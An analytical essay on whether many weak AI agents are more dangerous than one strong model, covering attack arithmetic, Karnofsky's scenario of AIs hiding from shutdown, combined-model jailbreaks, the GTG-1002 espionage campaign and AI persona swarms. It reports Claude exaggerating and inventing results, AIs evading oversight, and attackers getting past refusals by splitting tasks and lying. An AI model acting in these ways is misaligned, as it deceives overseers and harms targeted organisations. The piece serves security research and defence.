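At first, the two sides are unlikely to find the same flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more zero-days. Once each side has found more than half the flaws, their discoveries overlap more and the attacker has fewer zero-days. But if one zero-day is enough for a break-in, the defender gains little until it has found almost every flaw. Even when each side has found nine of the ten, there is a 90% chance that the attacker has the one the defender missed.

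Garfinkel and Dafoe compare the general pattern to a wall along a border. An attacker can go around half a wall, so completing the wall more than doubles its value. A defender benefits from growth in this way only if it can eventually cover every point of attack and covering a point is enough to hold it.

Missile defence probably fails that test. In the formula for attacks on a ship, if both sides double their missiles, each attacking missile still faces the same number of interceptors, so the number of hits doubles. The defender can't prevent this by filling the sky with interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Drones can hover and take on several attackers in turn, so a large enough defending swarm might form something like a complete wall. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this possibility "plausible but far from certain".

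They are also unsure whether automated searches for software flaws will favour attackers in the short term. More searching helps attackers at first, but automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders. In the table's example, if both sides find the same five flaws, the attacker has no zero-days instead of an expected 2.5. So the similarity between copies of a model, which weakens an attacking swarm, can also help a defender who uses the same model to find and fix flaws before the attacker does. In the long run, defenders need to find flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

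### Where software differs from a battlefield

Lanchester's square law depends on each side destroying the other's units. An attacker can replace a blocked AI agent by starting another copy from the same files, and the blocked agent usually does nothing to make it harder for the defender to block the next one. The calculation that thirty weak units match ten strong ones therefore has little bearing on a cyberattack. Models of saturation and repeated attempts fit better because neither requires units to destroy one another.

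Attackers still have to pay for tokens, and they may lose accounts, internet addresses or stolen passwords once defenders recognise them. An attacker with a million agents but only fifty usable accounts may manage no more attempts than one with fifty agents.

Software defences are also easy to copy. An interceptor stops one drone, but a patch to a program protects every system that installs it. If 300 agents all depend on the same flaw, one patch can make them all fail, much as Deutsche Telekom's router update stopped a variant of Mirai. Automatic filters can also check additional attempts with little extra effort. But systems without the patch remain vulnerable, and a swarm is well suited to searching for them.

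The damage from a single success also differs. An army may be able to keep fighting after twenty drones get through, whereas one stolen password might expose the records of every customer a company has. Other cyberattacks need several successes in a row. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Stuxnet, an American and Israeli attack that used four zero-days in Windows against Iran's Natanz nuclear facility.

Suppose an attack has four steps, and an agent has a 10% chance of completing each one. An agent that has to complete all four by itself succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, so the chance that at least one of 300 independent agents succeeds is only about 3%. If agents can pass on their progress, each step needs only one success, and 75 attempts at each step give a better than 99% chance of completing the attack with about the same amount of work. Defenders can take away much of this advantage if they notice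 the intrusion early enough to undo the completed steps, for instance by changing passwords the agents have shared.

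## The argument applied to AI (2022 to mid-2025)

Early writing about the dangers of advanced AI often imagined one system far more intelligent than any human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI with "cognitive superpowers" that could redesign itself, break into software around the world, manipulate people and develop weapons that no army could resist. Someone who expects that kind of AI will worry mainly about controlling a single system. Between 2022 and 2025, other writers argued that large numbers of less capable AIs could also be dangerous and might be harder to stop.

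### Hundreds of millions of human-level AIs

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) argued that AIs could defeat humanity through their numbers, even if each was only about as capable as a skilled person working remotely. Karnofsky, who at the time helped run Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, set aside why AIs might turn against people and asked whether they would win if they did.

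Karnofsky's answer depends on training an AI taking far more computation than running it. A developer that has just trained the first human-level AI can use the same computers to run copies of it. If training took 10^30 operations and one copy needs 10^14 operations per second to work at human speed, a copy uses about 3 × 10^21 operations a year. The computation used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. His own estimate, which draws on a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, is several hundred million. That is over a thousand times the workforce of Google or Intel, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers, so their number might reach billions.

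One objection is that people could switch the computers off. Karnofsky replies that the AIs could behave well until they had somewhere safe to run. They might persuade people to rent servers for them, or make a company's systems show normal work while the AIs did something else. Another objection is that rival companies and governments would all have AIs, which would keep one another in check. He answers that this won't help if the AIs have different goals from humans and cooperate against humans. Both replies rely on his starting assumption that AIs all over the world coordinate against humanity. He adopts it openly to see what would follow, but a reader who rejects it has little reason to accept the conclusion.

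The number of copies also depends on how much computation each one needs. Since late 2024, developers have improved their models' answers partly by letting them reason for longer, which takes more computation per answer. If a human-level copy needed a hundred times as much computation as in the example above, the same computers would run 3 million copies instead of 300 million. That is still more than ten times the workforce of Google or Intel, but it's no longer comparable to the population of a large country. The number would grow again as developers found ways to run the model with less computation, and the copies could do that work themselves.

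Karnofsky showed that an argument for catastrophe doesn't need a superintelligent AI. But each of his AIs might have the skills of a scientist or a software engineer, so his argument is about many copies of a strong model. It gives no reason to think that 300 million mediocre agents could cause a catastrophe.

### From capable AIs to weak ones

The claim about weak agents came from security researchers, who had begun at a 2023 workshop to treat attacks by groups of AI agents as a separate subject called multi-agent security. In a chapter on the subject in their February 2025 report, Hammond and colleagues wrote that botnets and teams of human hackers already pose a similar threat, but human coordination and fixed strategies limit how quickly they can adapt. AI agents, they wrote, could change their plans during an attack and divide the work among themselves. They thought a single advanced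 system would be simple to guard against by comparison, and warned against assuming that agents of limited ability are safe in large numbers. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues add that attackers can evade oversight more easily by spreading their activity across many agents.

These two judgements are not independent, because Christian Schroeder de Witt also led the security chapter of the earlier report. That report has 44 authors and includes a disclaimer that they don't all endorse every claim in it.

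Both works separate swarm attacks, which depend on the number of agents, from heterogeneous attacks, which depend on differences between the agents. One agent may have weaker safeguards than another, a special skill, or access to a particular system, or it may be in a different country.

Suppose a company has one agent that can read customer records but can't send anything outside the company, and another that can send emails but can't read the records. If both can write to the same folder, an attacker who controls them can steal the records. Adding a thousand copies of either agent would make no difference. Extra capacity, which helps a website survive a flood of requests, wouldn't prevent this theft, but removing the shared folder would.

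The argument that weak agents are harder to defend against can be set out as four premises:

1. A defender can watch and restrict one powerful AI system more easily than many weak ones.
2. A group of agents can do harm that the limits on each agent would prevent it from doing alone.
3. When many agents share the work, defenders struggle to tell who is responsible.
4. An attacker can afford enough agents and get them to work together.

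If all four are true, many weak agents may succeed where defenders would have stopped a powerful one.

### Is one powerful system easier to watch?

A defender who faces one AI has one record to read and one system to switch off. Hammond and colleagues claim only that defending against one system is easier than defending against many. They write that making a single advanced AI behave safely is "far from solved".

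But the number of things to watch is only part of the difficulty. A very capable AI might understand how its monitors work and plan around them, which fifty weak agents might be unable to do. Similarly, an auditor may find it easier to catch fifty clerks who each take money from the till than one finance director who knows how the audits work.

Predicting what even one agent will do also has mathematical limits. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no program can reliably predict, for every agent with general computing tools, whether it will do something dangerous. The proof uses an agent that starts a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. To predict what the agent will do, a checker has to predict whether the harmless program will finish. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do this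 for all programs.

Real computers have limited memory and time, so a checker could in principle work through every possibility, but that may take far too long. Suppose an agent's memory holds L entries, each a whole number from 0 to B, and the checker can only test how the agent responds to different memories. Franco and Gershenson show that a checker that is always right needs at least (B + 1)^L + L − 1 tests in the worst case. With six entries from 0 to 9, that is 1,000,005 tests, and each extra entry multiplies the number by about ten. Most agents are probably easier to check than the ones in these proofs, and a defender who can interrupt an agent doesn't have to predict everything it will do, but even a single agent can still be hard to examine.

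A single powerful system could copy itself or give instructions to thousands of cheaper agents. Karnofsky thought this might be even more dangerous in a world with few AIs, because an AI that copied itself would have little competition for server space. Defenders therefore can't treat one strong agent and many weak ones as alternatives, since the first may turn into the second.

While a frontier model runs only on its maker's machines, the maker can monitor every copy, whether there are ten or ten million. Nobody can do that for an open-weight model. The premise is more convincing as a comparison between these two kinds of model than between strong and weak agents. Defenders are more likely to be unable to monitor many weak agents, because small open-weight models are easy to run, but they would be unable to monitor a strong open-weight model too.

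Some defenders already plan for attacks from several machines. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that when attackers control several machines on a network, security specialists usually assume the worst case, that one very powerful adversary controls them all. The complaint that defences expect one large threat therefore applies better to AI companies' tests and account monitoring than to network security in general.

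### Does a limit on each agent limit the group?

The answer depends on what the limit restricts.

| Limit on each agent | When a group can get around it |
|---|---|
| Number of requests | When the attacker has more accounts |
| Access to information | When agents can pass on what they learn |
| Refusal to do harmful work | When another agent will do the refused part, or when no part looks harmful |
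| Ability | When the task divides into parts that weak agents can do, or when many attempts make up for a low success rate |

For the first three kinds of limit, the premise is fairly secure. Franco and Gershenson prove that individually safe agents can be unsafe together, and the customer records example shows how little this takes. But the proof doesn't show how common unsafe combinations are, or that larger groups are more dangerous than pairs.

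Limits on ability are harder to get around. According to Hammond and colleagues, a group can have an ability that none of its members has. A termite colony can build a mound, for example, but a single termite might not be able to. They suggest that AI systems for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and making new chemicals could similarly combine into a system that designs dangerous compounds. They call discussion of such effects among advanced AI agents "necessarily quite speculative". Their chapter on group abilities and goals is the only risk chapter without a case study, because they knew of no clear example involving such agents.

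Jones and colleagues tested combined attacks by pairing a capable but cautious model with a weaker, less restricted one. The capable model did the difficult parts. The experiment supports the claim that combining models can get past refusals, but it doesn't show that weak models alone can replace a strong one.

A single agent could also split up a task by requesting the same harmless-looking pieces one after another over several weeks. Using many accounts helps the attacker only if the defender examines each account's history and would have noticed the pattern if all the requests had come from one account. A defender who remembers nothing from one session to the next is vulnerable to both approaches.

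Defenders can also set limits on a group of agents as a whole. A company can set one shared allowance for all of a customer's agents, or block access to customer records for any agent that shares a folder with an agent that can send email. These measures still depend on the defender knowing which agents belong together.

### Does spreading the work hide who is responsible?

Hammond and colleagues argue that responsibility for a breach is hard to assign when many different agents were involved, and that this slows defence and recovery. One practical reason, according to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, is that most organisations let their agents log in with accounts made for people or other software. If an employee's assistant asks a travel agent to book a flight, and the travel agent asks a payment agent to pay, all three may be using the employee's account. The records then show that the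 employee made the payment. If the payment was fraudulent, an investigator may be unable to tell which agent caused it.

Finding the agent that carried out a step is different from finding the person behind an attack. Mirai used hundreds of thousands of other people's devices, yet its author's name became public within months. Someone had to write that program, and a group of AI agents also needs someone to start it and usually to pay for it. If the agents run on a commercial model, its maker may have payment details and a record of what each account requested. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on hijacked computers leaves investigators much less evidence.

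An attack may also happen without anyone ordering it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues distinguish harm that a human asked for from harm that results from what a model learned in training, and add that many cases may be a mixture. The damage can look the same, but the remedy is different. Closing an account may stop a criminal who gave the orders. If the behaviour comes from training, the developer has to change the model, or other customers' agents may do the same thing.

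Hammond and colleagues explain that the law may hold neither the developer nor the user liable if neither of them intended the harm or should have expected it. When several parties are liable, the existing rule of joint and several liability helps by letting a victim claim the full amount from any one of them, but the victim still has to identify at least one.

Defenders can often stop an attack without knowing who is behind it, by changing a stolen password, fixing a flaw or disconnecting a server while the investigation continues. Dispersal makes it harder to deter or punish attackers, and it may help them return. It protects an attack already in progress only if defenders must identify all the agents to stop it.

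### Can an attacker afford and direct enough agents?

An attacker needs agents that are cheap enough to run in large numbers but capable enough to be useful. Running many highly capable agents quickly becomes expensive. Hammond and colleagues mention that the expense of running many copies of a model is an obstacle even to studying them. Researchers had few direct measurements of the trade-off between cost and capability before 2026.

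The weakness of cheap agents also undermines the reason for thinking they are worse than a botnet. Hammond and colleagues expect AI agents to be more dangerous because they can plan, adapt and divide up tasks, but weak models do these things badly. An agent that cannot change its plan when something goes wrong is not much of an improvement on Mirai's bots, which cost their operators almost nothing.

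An attacker could solve this by having a strong agent direct the weak ones, planning the attack and interpreting the results while they do the repetitive work. But then the defender does face a powerful system, and stopping it might stop the whole attack. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that central planners are bottlenecks and single points of failure. Groups without a central planner are harder to disable, but their members have to agree on what to do by exchanging messages, even if some of them have failed or the defender has taken them over.

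The planner may still be hard to catch, because it might need to work for only a few minutes and its requests could look like ordinary project management. A skilled person could also do the planning, leaving no powerful AI to find. A mixed group like this seems a more realistic threat than one made up entirely of weak agents. Restricting frontier models therefore remains useful, because it can deprive such a group of its best planner.

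### One dominant AI or several

Some writers think many AIs would make the world safer than one. In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare a future dominated by one superintelligent AI with a future in which several compete and cooperate. They suppose that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about 10% of them will be on humanity's side, and people may be able to form alliances with some of the rest, as small countries do with larger ones.

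If each AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values, the chance that at least one of 20 does is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. This assumes that the AIs' values are independent. If all 20 are copies of the same model, they probably either all share humanity's values or all fail to, and the chance is again 10%. Even if the values are independent, one friendly AI among 20 may be too weak to help. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that wars between AIs could harm people even if many of the AIs were friendly. They call their preference for several AIs tentative.

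Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also doubt that several AIs would survive. In their model, the first AI tries to disable its rivals before they can protect themselves. Let A be the time it needs to prepare an attack, D the time a rival needs to prepare a defence, and L the rival's delay in getting started. The first AI wins if A < L + D, so a rival that starts late must prepare its defence faster than the first AI prepares its attack. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 and the rival is 15 days behind, the rival is ready on day 18 and survives. If an attack takes 6 days and the rival is 60 days behind, the rival loses however quickly it can prepare a defence. They think that attacks may well be quicker to prepare than defences, partly because a small investment in finding software flaws tends to favour the attacker.

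This is compatible with the warning about swarms, because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count AIs with separate aims, which can oppose one another. A thousand agents working for the same attacker share one aim, so they count as a single AI. Someone can therefore hope for several rival AIs and also fear a large swarm that belongs to one of them. Karnofsky's reply to the balance-of-power objection is that the rivals might join forces, which would turn them into one large swarm with a shared aim.

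A similar disagreement exists about how to build agents for ordinary use. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) raises the concern that concentrating intelligence and control in single agents makes safety problems worse. It describes designs that divide access to software tools among specialised agents, so an attacker who takes over one agent gets only part of the access. But if the agents can pass requests to one another, the attacker may be able to recombine those parts, as with the two agents and the customer records.

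Hammond and colleagues accept that groups of agents could be more robust than single ones. Agents can help watch for attacks, and a well-designed group might keep working when some of its members fail. Several proposals for controlling advanced AI also use one AI to check another. Those proposals depend on the two AIs not cooperating against the people in charge, and the researchers found very few studies of whether they would.

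By the end of 2025, the idea had spread from attacks to AI development in general. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it. Developers who tested the agents one at a time might not notice that the group had reached that level. The agents would have complementary skills, so a million copies of one limited agent would not be enough.

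## The first evidence from combined models and an espionage campaign (2024 and 2025)

Two experiments in 2024 were among the first to measure what AI models can do together in an attack. In both, the groups that did well relied on one of the leading models of the time. In November 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that spies had used AI agents. The spies also relied on one of the leading models.

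### Two experiments in 2024

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested whether AI models could produce programs with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, a frontier model, and Llama 2 70B, a weaker open-weight model, succeeded 43% of the time together, but neither exceeded about 3% alone. Other pairs gained less. Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% of the time with Claude 3 Opus.

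One AI model wrote the 300 test cases and another graded the results, so the exact percentages may not hold for real attacks. The researchers count a thousand copies of one model as a single model, so the result doesn't show whether large numbers give attackers an advantage.

*Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) compared a team of agents with a lone agent on 14 real flaws in web software. All the agents ran on GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's best models, and none received a description of the flaws. In the team, one agent planned the attack, a second chose which specialists to use, and the specialists carried it out. The team succeeded 4.3 times as often as the lone agent when each had one try, and twice as often when each had five.

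A single try by the team could include several runs by the same specialist, so extra attempts may explain some of its advantage. The team exploited none of the flaws when the researchers ran it on two open-weight models instead. Those agents refused more often and tended to repeat the same failed approach, and organising them into a team fixed neither problem.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attempt to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The company believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI.

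Most of the attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins, and The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) puts the number at no more than four of the 30 targets. Some early coverage mistook all 30 for victims. The attackers stole sensitive information in some of the break-ins. Anthropic said the attackers had not broken into the US government's systems, but wouldn't say whether they had tried.

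The agents ran on Claude through Claude Code, a product that lets the model write and run programs. A human operator chose a target, and the attackers' software then set groups of Claude copies to work on it. Some copies coordinated the work and others carried out the tasks. The software collected their results and used them to set the next tasks, so what one copy did depended on what others had found. That makes the group a swarm, though a central program directed it. The system could work on several targets at once and resume a job days later.

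Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work of running the attacks. In one of its examples, the agents worked for one to four hours and needed two to ten minutes of a person's time. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, testified to Congress in December 2025. The hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), gives his preliminary view that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human operator.

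Neither estimate seems to count the work of building the software that directed the agents. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called this the hardest part of the operation and said people had to do it. An attacker can use the same software against many targets, so the work per target falls as the campaign grows. But a group without skilled programmers might not have been able to start.

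People also kept control of the main decisions. They approved the move from studying a target to attacking it, the use of stolen login details, and the final choice of what data to take. Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign. If each of the 30 targets had needed six, the total would have been 180, which one person could make in a few weeks. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that some of these interventions were little more than telling Claude to continue or asking whether it was sure.

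Anthropic found that Claude often exaggerated what it had achieved and sometimes invented results. It reported login details that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results before relying on them, which slowed the espionage campaign.

This need for checking limits how much an attacker gains from adding agents. If an operator can check 50 results a day and the agents already produce 50, doubling the number of agents mostly creates a backlog. Software can do some of the checking, such as testing whether a password works. Judging whether a stolen document is valuable is harder, and an operator who trusts the agents' judgement may spend days on information that was already public.

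### How dividing the work hid its purpose

Each task the agents received looked legitimate on its own, because attackers do many of the same things as the security specialists companies hire to look for weaknesses in their systems.

Dividing the work weakened two defences. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful work, but a copy given only one part of the job had less reason to refuse. The attackers also spread the tasks over many accounts, each with its own copies of Claude, which made per-agent monitoring less effective. In written testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham said that separating work like this often makes the parts seem harmless.

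But the operators also lied to Claude, claiming to work for legitimate security firms. Anthropic does not estimate how much each deception contributed. The lie alone might have been enough to get Claude to do some of the work, even if it had not been split into smaller tasks, and some of those tasks might have seemed innocent without the lie. The campaign shows that the two deceptions together worked for a time, which is weaker evidence than an experiment that tested each one separately.

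Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first attack activity it could confirm. One of its automated systems for spotting misuse raised an alarm, and a person began to investigate. Anthropic says it caught the campaign because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the agents made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected the error the next day.) The attackers had spread the work out to hide its purpose, but the volume of work helped to expose them.

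Once investigators knew what to look for, they could connect the accounts because Anthropic supervised every copy of Claude. Over the next ten days they banned accounts as they identified them, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic also began developing better ways to detect attacks spread across many accounts.

Closing the accounts did not undo the break-ins. Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to some victims' systems to other teams for longer operations. A two-week delay can therefore give a spy enough time, even if the agents never work again.

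### Doubts about the evidence

Many security specialists complained that they couldn't check Anthropic's account. Such reports usually include indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses or the digital fingerprints of malicious files. Other organisations can search their own networks for these traces. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender made a similar criticism in the BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks*, calling Anthropic's claims bold and speculative.

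Anthropic could have published more. A month earlier, the security company Volexity had included indicators of compromise in its report on another group, which it linked to China and believed was using language models. The Stack contrasted the two reports in its account of the backlash against Anthropic.

Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared its indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but hadn't wanted to publish them. That may have helped those organisations protect themselves, but it did not let independent researchers test Anthropic's conclusions. Anthropic was more open the following year. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers later campaigns, includes indicators, and Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*,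 reported that security experts had largely applauded it.

Critics also questioned whether the campaign was new. Beaumont said that the attackers used ready-made methods that defenders could already detect. In an Ars Technica article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, other researchers compared AI to hacking toolkits that have existed for decades without making attackers much more capable. Graham conceded to the House Committee on Homeland Security that the campaign involved no fundamentally new techniques. Anthropic claims that AI let the attackers use existing techniques faster and at greater scale.

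These positions are compatible. Defences that can detect a known method may detect it whether a person or an agent uses it. But many organisations have poor defences, and attackers have not had enough skilled people to try known methods against all of them. If one operator can now do the work of ten, more of those organisations may face a serious attempt.

The evidence lacks a comparison with ordinary software, which hackers used to automate much of their work long before language models existed. If conventional tools could have handled half of the work in this campaign, the agents would have added only 30 to 40 percentage points to reach Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90%. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but noted that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had needed to step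 in. Klein told CyberScoop that the campaign was "not fully automatic or fully agentic", a more modest description than some of Anthropic's published language.

Anthropic's identification of the attackers is also hard to check. Klein cited similarities to the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state groups, and targets that would have interested China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday, and Graham added that they took lunch breaks. Working hours are weak evidence, because millions of people share them and a careful attacker can imitate them. The evidence about infrastructure is probably stronger, but Anthropic has kept most of it private. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied involvement. In September 2026, Anthropic called the campaign "suspected state-sponsored", which is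 more cautious than the "high confidence" it first expressed.

Some critics suspected a commercial or political motive. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open models out of existence, according to The Stack. Meta also had an interest in the matter, since it had released several leading open-weight models. In Congress, Graham used the espionage campaign to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, a policy that would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. These interests are a reason to want independent evidence, but they don't show that Anthropic's account is false. The company was also admitting that attackers had got past its safeguards.

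### Why the attackers chose a strong model

Claude was an odd choice for spies who wanted to stay hidden. They could have downloaded an open-weight model, removed its restrictions and run it where no AI company could watch. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it would have made more sense for a Chinese state group to build its own system. Saade suggested that the attackers wanted to be noticed, perhaps to show the American government what they could do.

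Graham had a simpler explanation. He told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the attackers probably chose Claude because it was especially good at writing code and working as an agent. If so, they accepted a greater risk of detection to use a stronger model, when they could have run weaker ones under much less supervision. That would be evidence that cheap agents couldn't replace a strong one in 2025, at least for this kind of work. But if Saade is right, the choice of model is weak evidence about which agents would have been most effective.

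Under either explanation, the campaign did not test weak agents, because all the known agents were copies of a strong commercial model, directed by people. There is also no comparison with a single copy of Claude attacking the same organisations one after another, which would have taken longer but might have broken into the same ones. The campaign is better evidence that dividing up work can hide an attacker's intent, since the attackers got useful work from a model trained to refuse them and went undetected long enough to break into several organisations.

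Graham warned in December 2025 that many existing models could soon be capable of a similar attack. If open-weight models are among them, attackers will no longer have to choose between a strong model and one that no provider monitors.

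## Coordinated false personas online (2025 and 2026)

The GTG-1002 spies needed a model that could write code and move through other people's networks. Writing a believable comment under a news story takes much less ability, and many open-weight models can do it. Influence campaigns, which try to change what people believe or how they vote, may therefore suit cheap agents better than espionage does. They can also succeed without breaking into anything, as long as enough readers believe the agents' accounts belong to people.

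### From copied messages to lasting personas

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warned in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that groups of AI agents could fake public agreement. Their article in the journal Science has 22 authors, including computer scientists, psychologists, Nick Bostrom and the journalist Maria Ressa. They report no new experiment and describe the harms as possible outcomes that depend partly on how companies design and run their platforms. (The lead author, Daniel Thilo Schroeder, is a different person from Christian Schroeder de Witt, who studies multi-agent security.)

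They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

1. keep lasting identities and memories;
2. work towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content;
3. adapt in real time to the responses of people and platforms;
4. need very little human oversight; and
5. can operate on several platforms.

Operators of older bots had many accounts repeat the same message on a schedule so that a platform's ranking software would treat it as popular. An AI agent posing as a retired teacher could instead remember last month's argument with a neighbour and take it up again. A swarm could also test many versions of a message and spread the ones people respond to.

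Schroeder and colleagues use Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter to show the limits of human labour. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that paid people to run false accounts, reached a narrow audience, with 1% of users seeing 70% of its content. Researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI could remove some of the limits on the cost and speed of such campaigns. But cheaper content would help a campaign only if it had too little content, and one that mostly reaches the same few people may instead need a wider audience.

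### Why apparent agreement persuades

People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, which is usually sensible. Suppose you have no idea whether a local mechanic is honest, and each person you ask is right 60% of the time. One favourable opinion raises the chance that the mechanic is honest from 50% to 60%. Ten from people who judged independently raise it to about 98%, because each one multiplies the odds by 1.5, bringing them to about 58 to 1.

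If one person wrote all ten opinions, they count as one opinion at most, so you should be at most 60% confident. If the mechanic wrote them, they aren't evidence at all. A reader who mistakes them for independent opinions will be far too confident, even if none of the ten messages is persuasive alone. Daniel Thilo Schroeder calls this "synthetic consensus" in UBC's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026). Real people may then sincerely repeat the opinion.

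This kind of deception needs many apparent people, but one capable model could write for a thousand accounts, much as one party can pose as many in a Sybil attack. Correlated failure matters less here, because three hundred similar agents can look like separate supporters until somebody compares them.

To show that AI can persuade people, Schroeder and colleagues cite laboratory work in which language models changed deeply held beliefs. Each participant talked to one chatbot that answered their particular arguments. The experiment is good evidence that a single capable model can persuade a willing listener, but it did not test whether a crowd of accounts would be more persuasive.

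### Simulated campaigns

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, tested what coordination adds. They built a small imitation of Twitter with 50 users, all AI agents. Ten were operators, told to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real accounts from the 2020 American election. Half of these users leaned towards the campaign's view and half against it.

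The experiment compared three conditions, running each three times for 50 rounds. In the first, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew which accounts were their teammates. In the third, they met privately every five rounds to review their results and propose tactics, and an orchestrator ranked the five best proposals for everyone to follow.

| Average result | Knew only the goal | Knew their teammates | Planned together |
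|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to teammates' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Re-shares by ordinary users, per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users, per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Posts in the chain that an operator's post set off | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 |
| Evenness of engagement across ordinary users (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Telling the operators who their teammates were made them support one another about as much as regular meetings did. They copied posts that had already done well and re-shared each other's messages without anyone telling them to. An attacker may therefore need to do very little to coordinate a group like this. However, ordinary users re-shared the operators' posts more when the operators held meetings (59% more than in the first condition) than when they only knew who their teammates were (36% more).

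The extra re-shares did not come from a broader audience. More than 80% of sympathetic users used the hashtag after seeing ten posts or fewer, while opponents needed to see many more. Orlando and colleagues also point out that using a hashtag doesn't imply agreement.

Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, said in USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) that such agents can now organise campaigns fully automatically. The announcement adds that their conversations seem genuine because every post is slightly different. But the operators' posts scored about 0.9 on a scale of similarity in meaning, compared with about 0.6 for ordinary users' posts. Some of that gap is unsurprising, because the operators were all promoting one candidate. A better test would compare their posts with those of sincere supporters of the same candidate.

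The operators also made up a fifth of all users in the simulation, which gave them a large advantage. To match that share, a campaign aimed at 8 million real people would need 2 million accounts. A neighbourhood group or a small political forum could more plausibly have ten false members among forty real ones, so the result may apply better to small communities than to whole countries.

AI agents also don't necessarily react to a campaign as people would. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) cites reviews that found most simulation studies of this kind judge whether the agents' behaviour looks believable but don't compare it numerically with real data. Nearly all report only one run. Orlando and colleagues did better by repeating each condition and basing their measures on tactics from real campaigns, but their audience was still artificial. People may also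 behave differently if they suspect they are talking to machines.

*IO Factory* (2026) describes a simulation that measures changes in belief as well as re-shares. It runs the same artificial population with and without the operators, and counts only the additional movement towards the campaign's position. If 4% of the population would have moved anyway and 7% move when the operators are present, the measured effect is three percentage points. TechLetters' *We ran the first fully autonomous end-to-end information operation* explains that the operation ran autonomously, with a manager agent that could revise its guidance as results came in and operators that chose their own actions. Everyone it tried to persuade was simulated. Real campaigns can't be measured this way, because there is no identical population without the campaign to compare against.

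### Campaigns that investigators have found

The closest real examples to these simulations became public in September 2026. A New York Times story, republished as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), reported that Iran, China and two Israeli companies had each used agents built on Chinese open-weight models. According to American officials and security researchers, hundreds of agents opened networks of false accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, filled them with posts and coordinated their messages. The operators had mostly turned off the safeguards that normally make a model refuse. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in large cities, and nearly 80,000 people followed them in the first half of the year.

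The officials and researchers called the campaigns crude. A follower count also measures only how many people followed an account, not why. Some may have followed the Iranian accounts for their jokes, since those accounts posted popular memes as well as political attacks.

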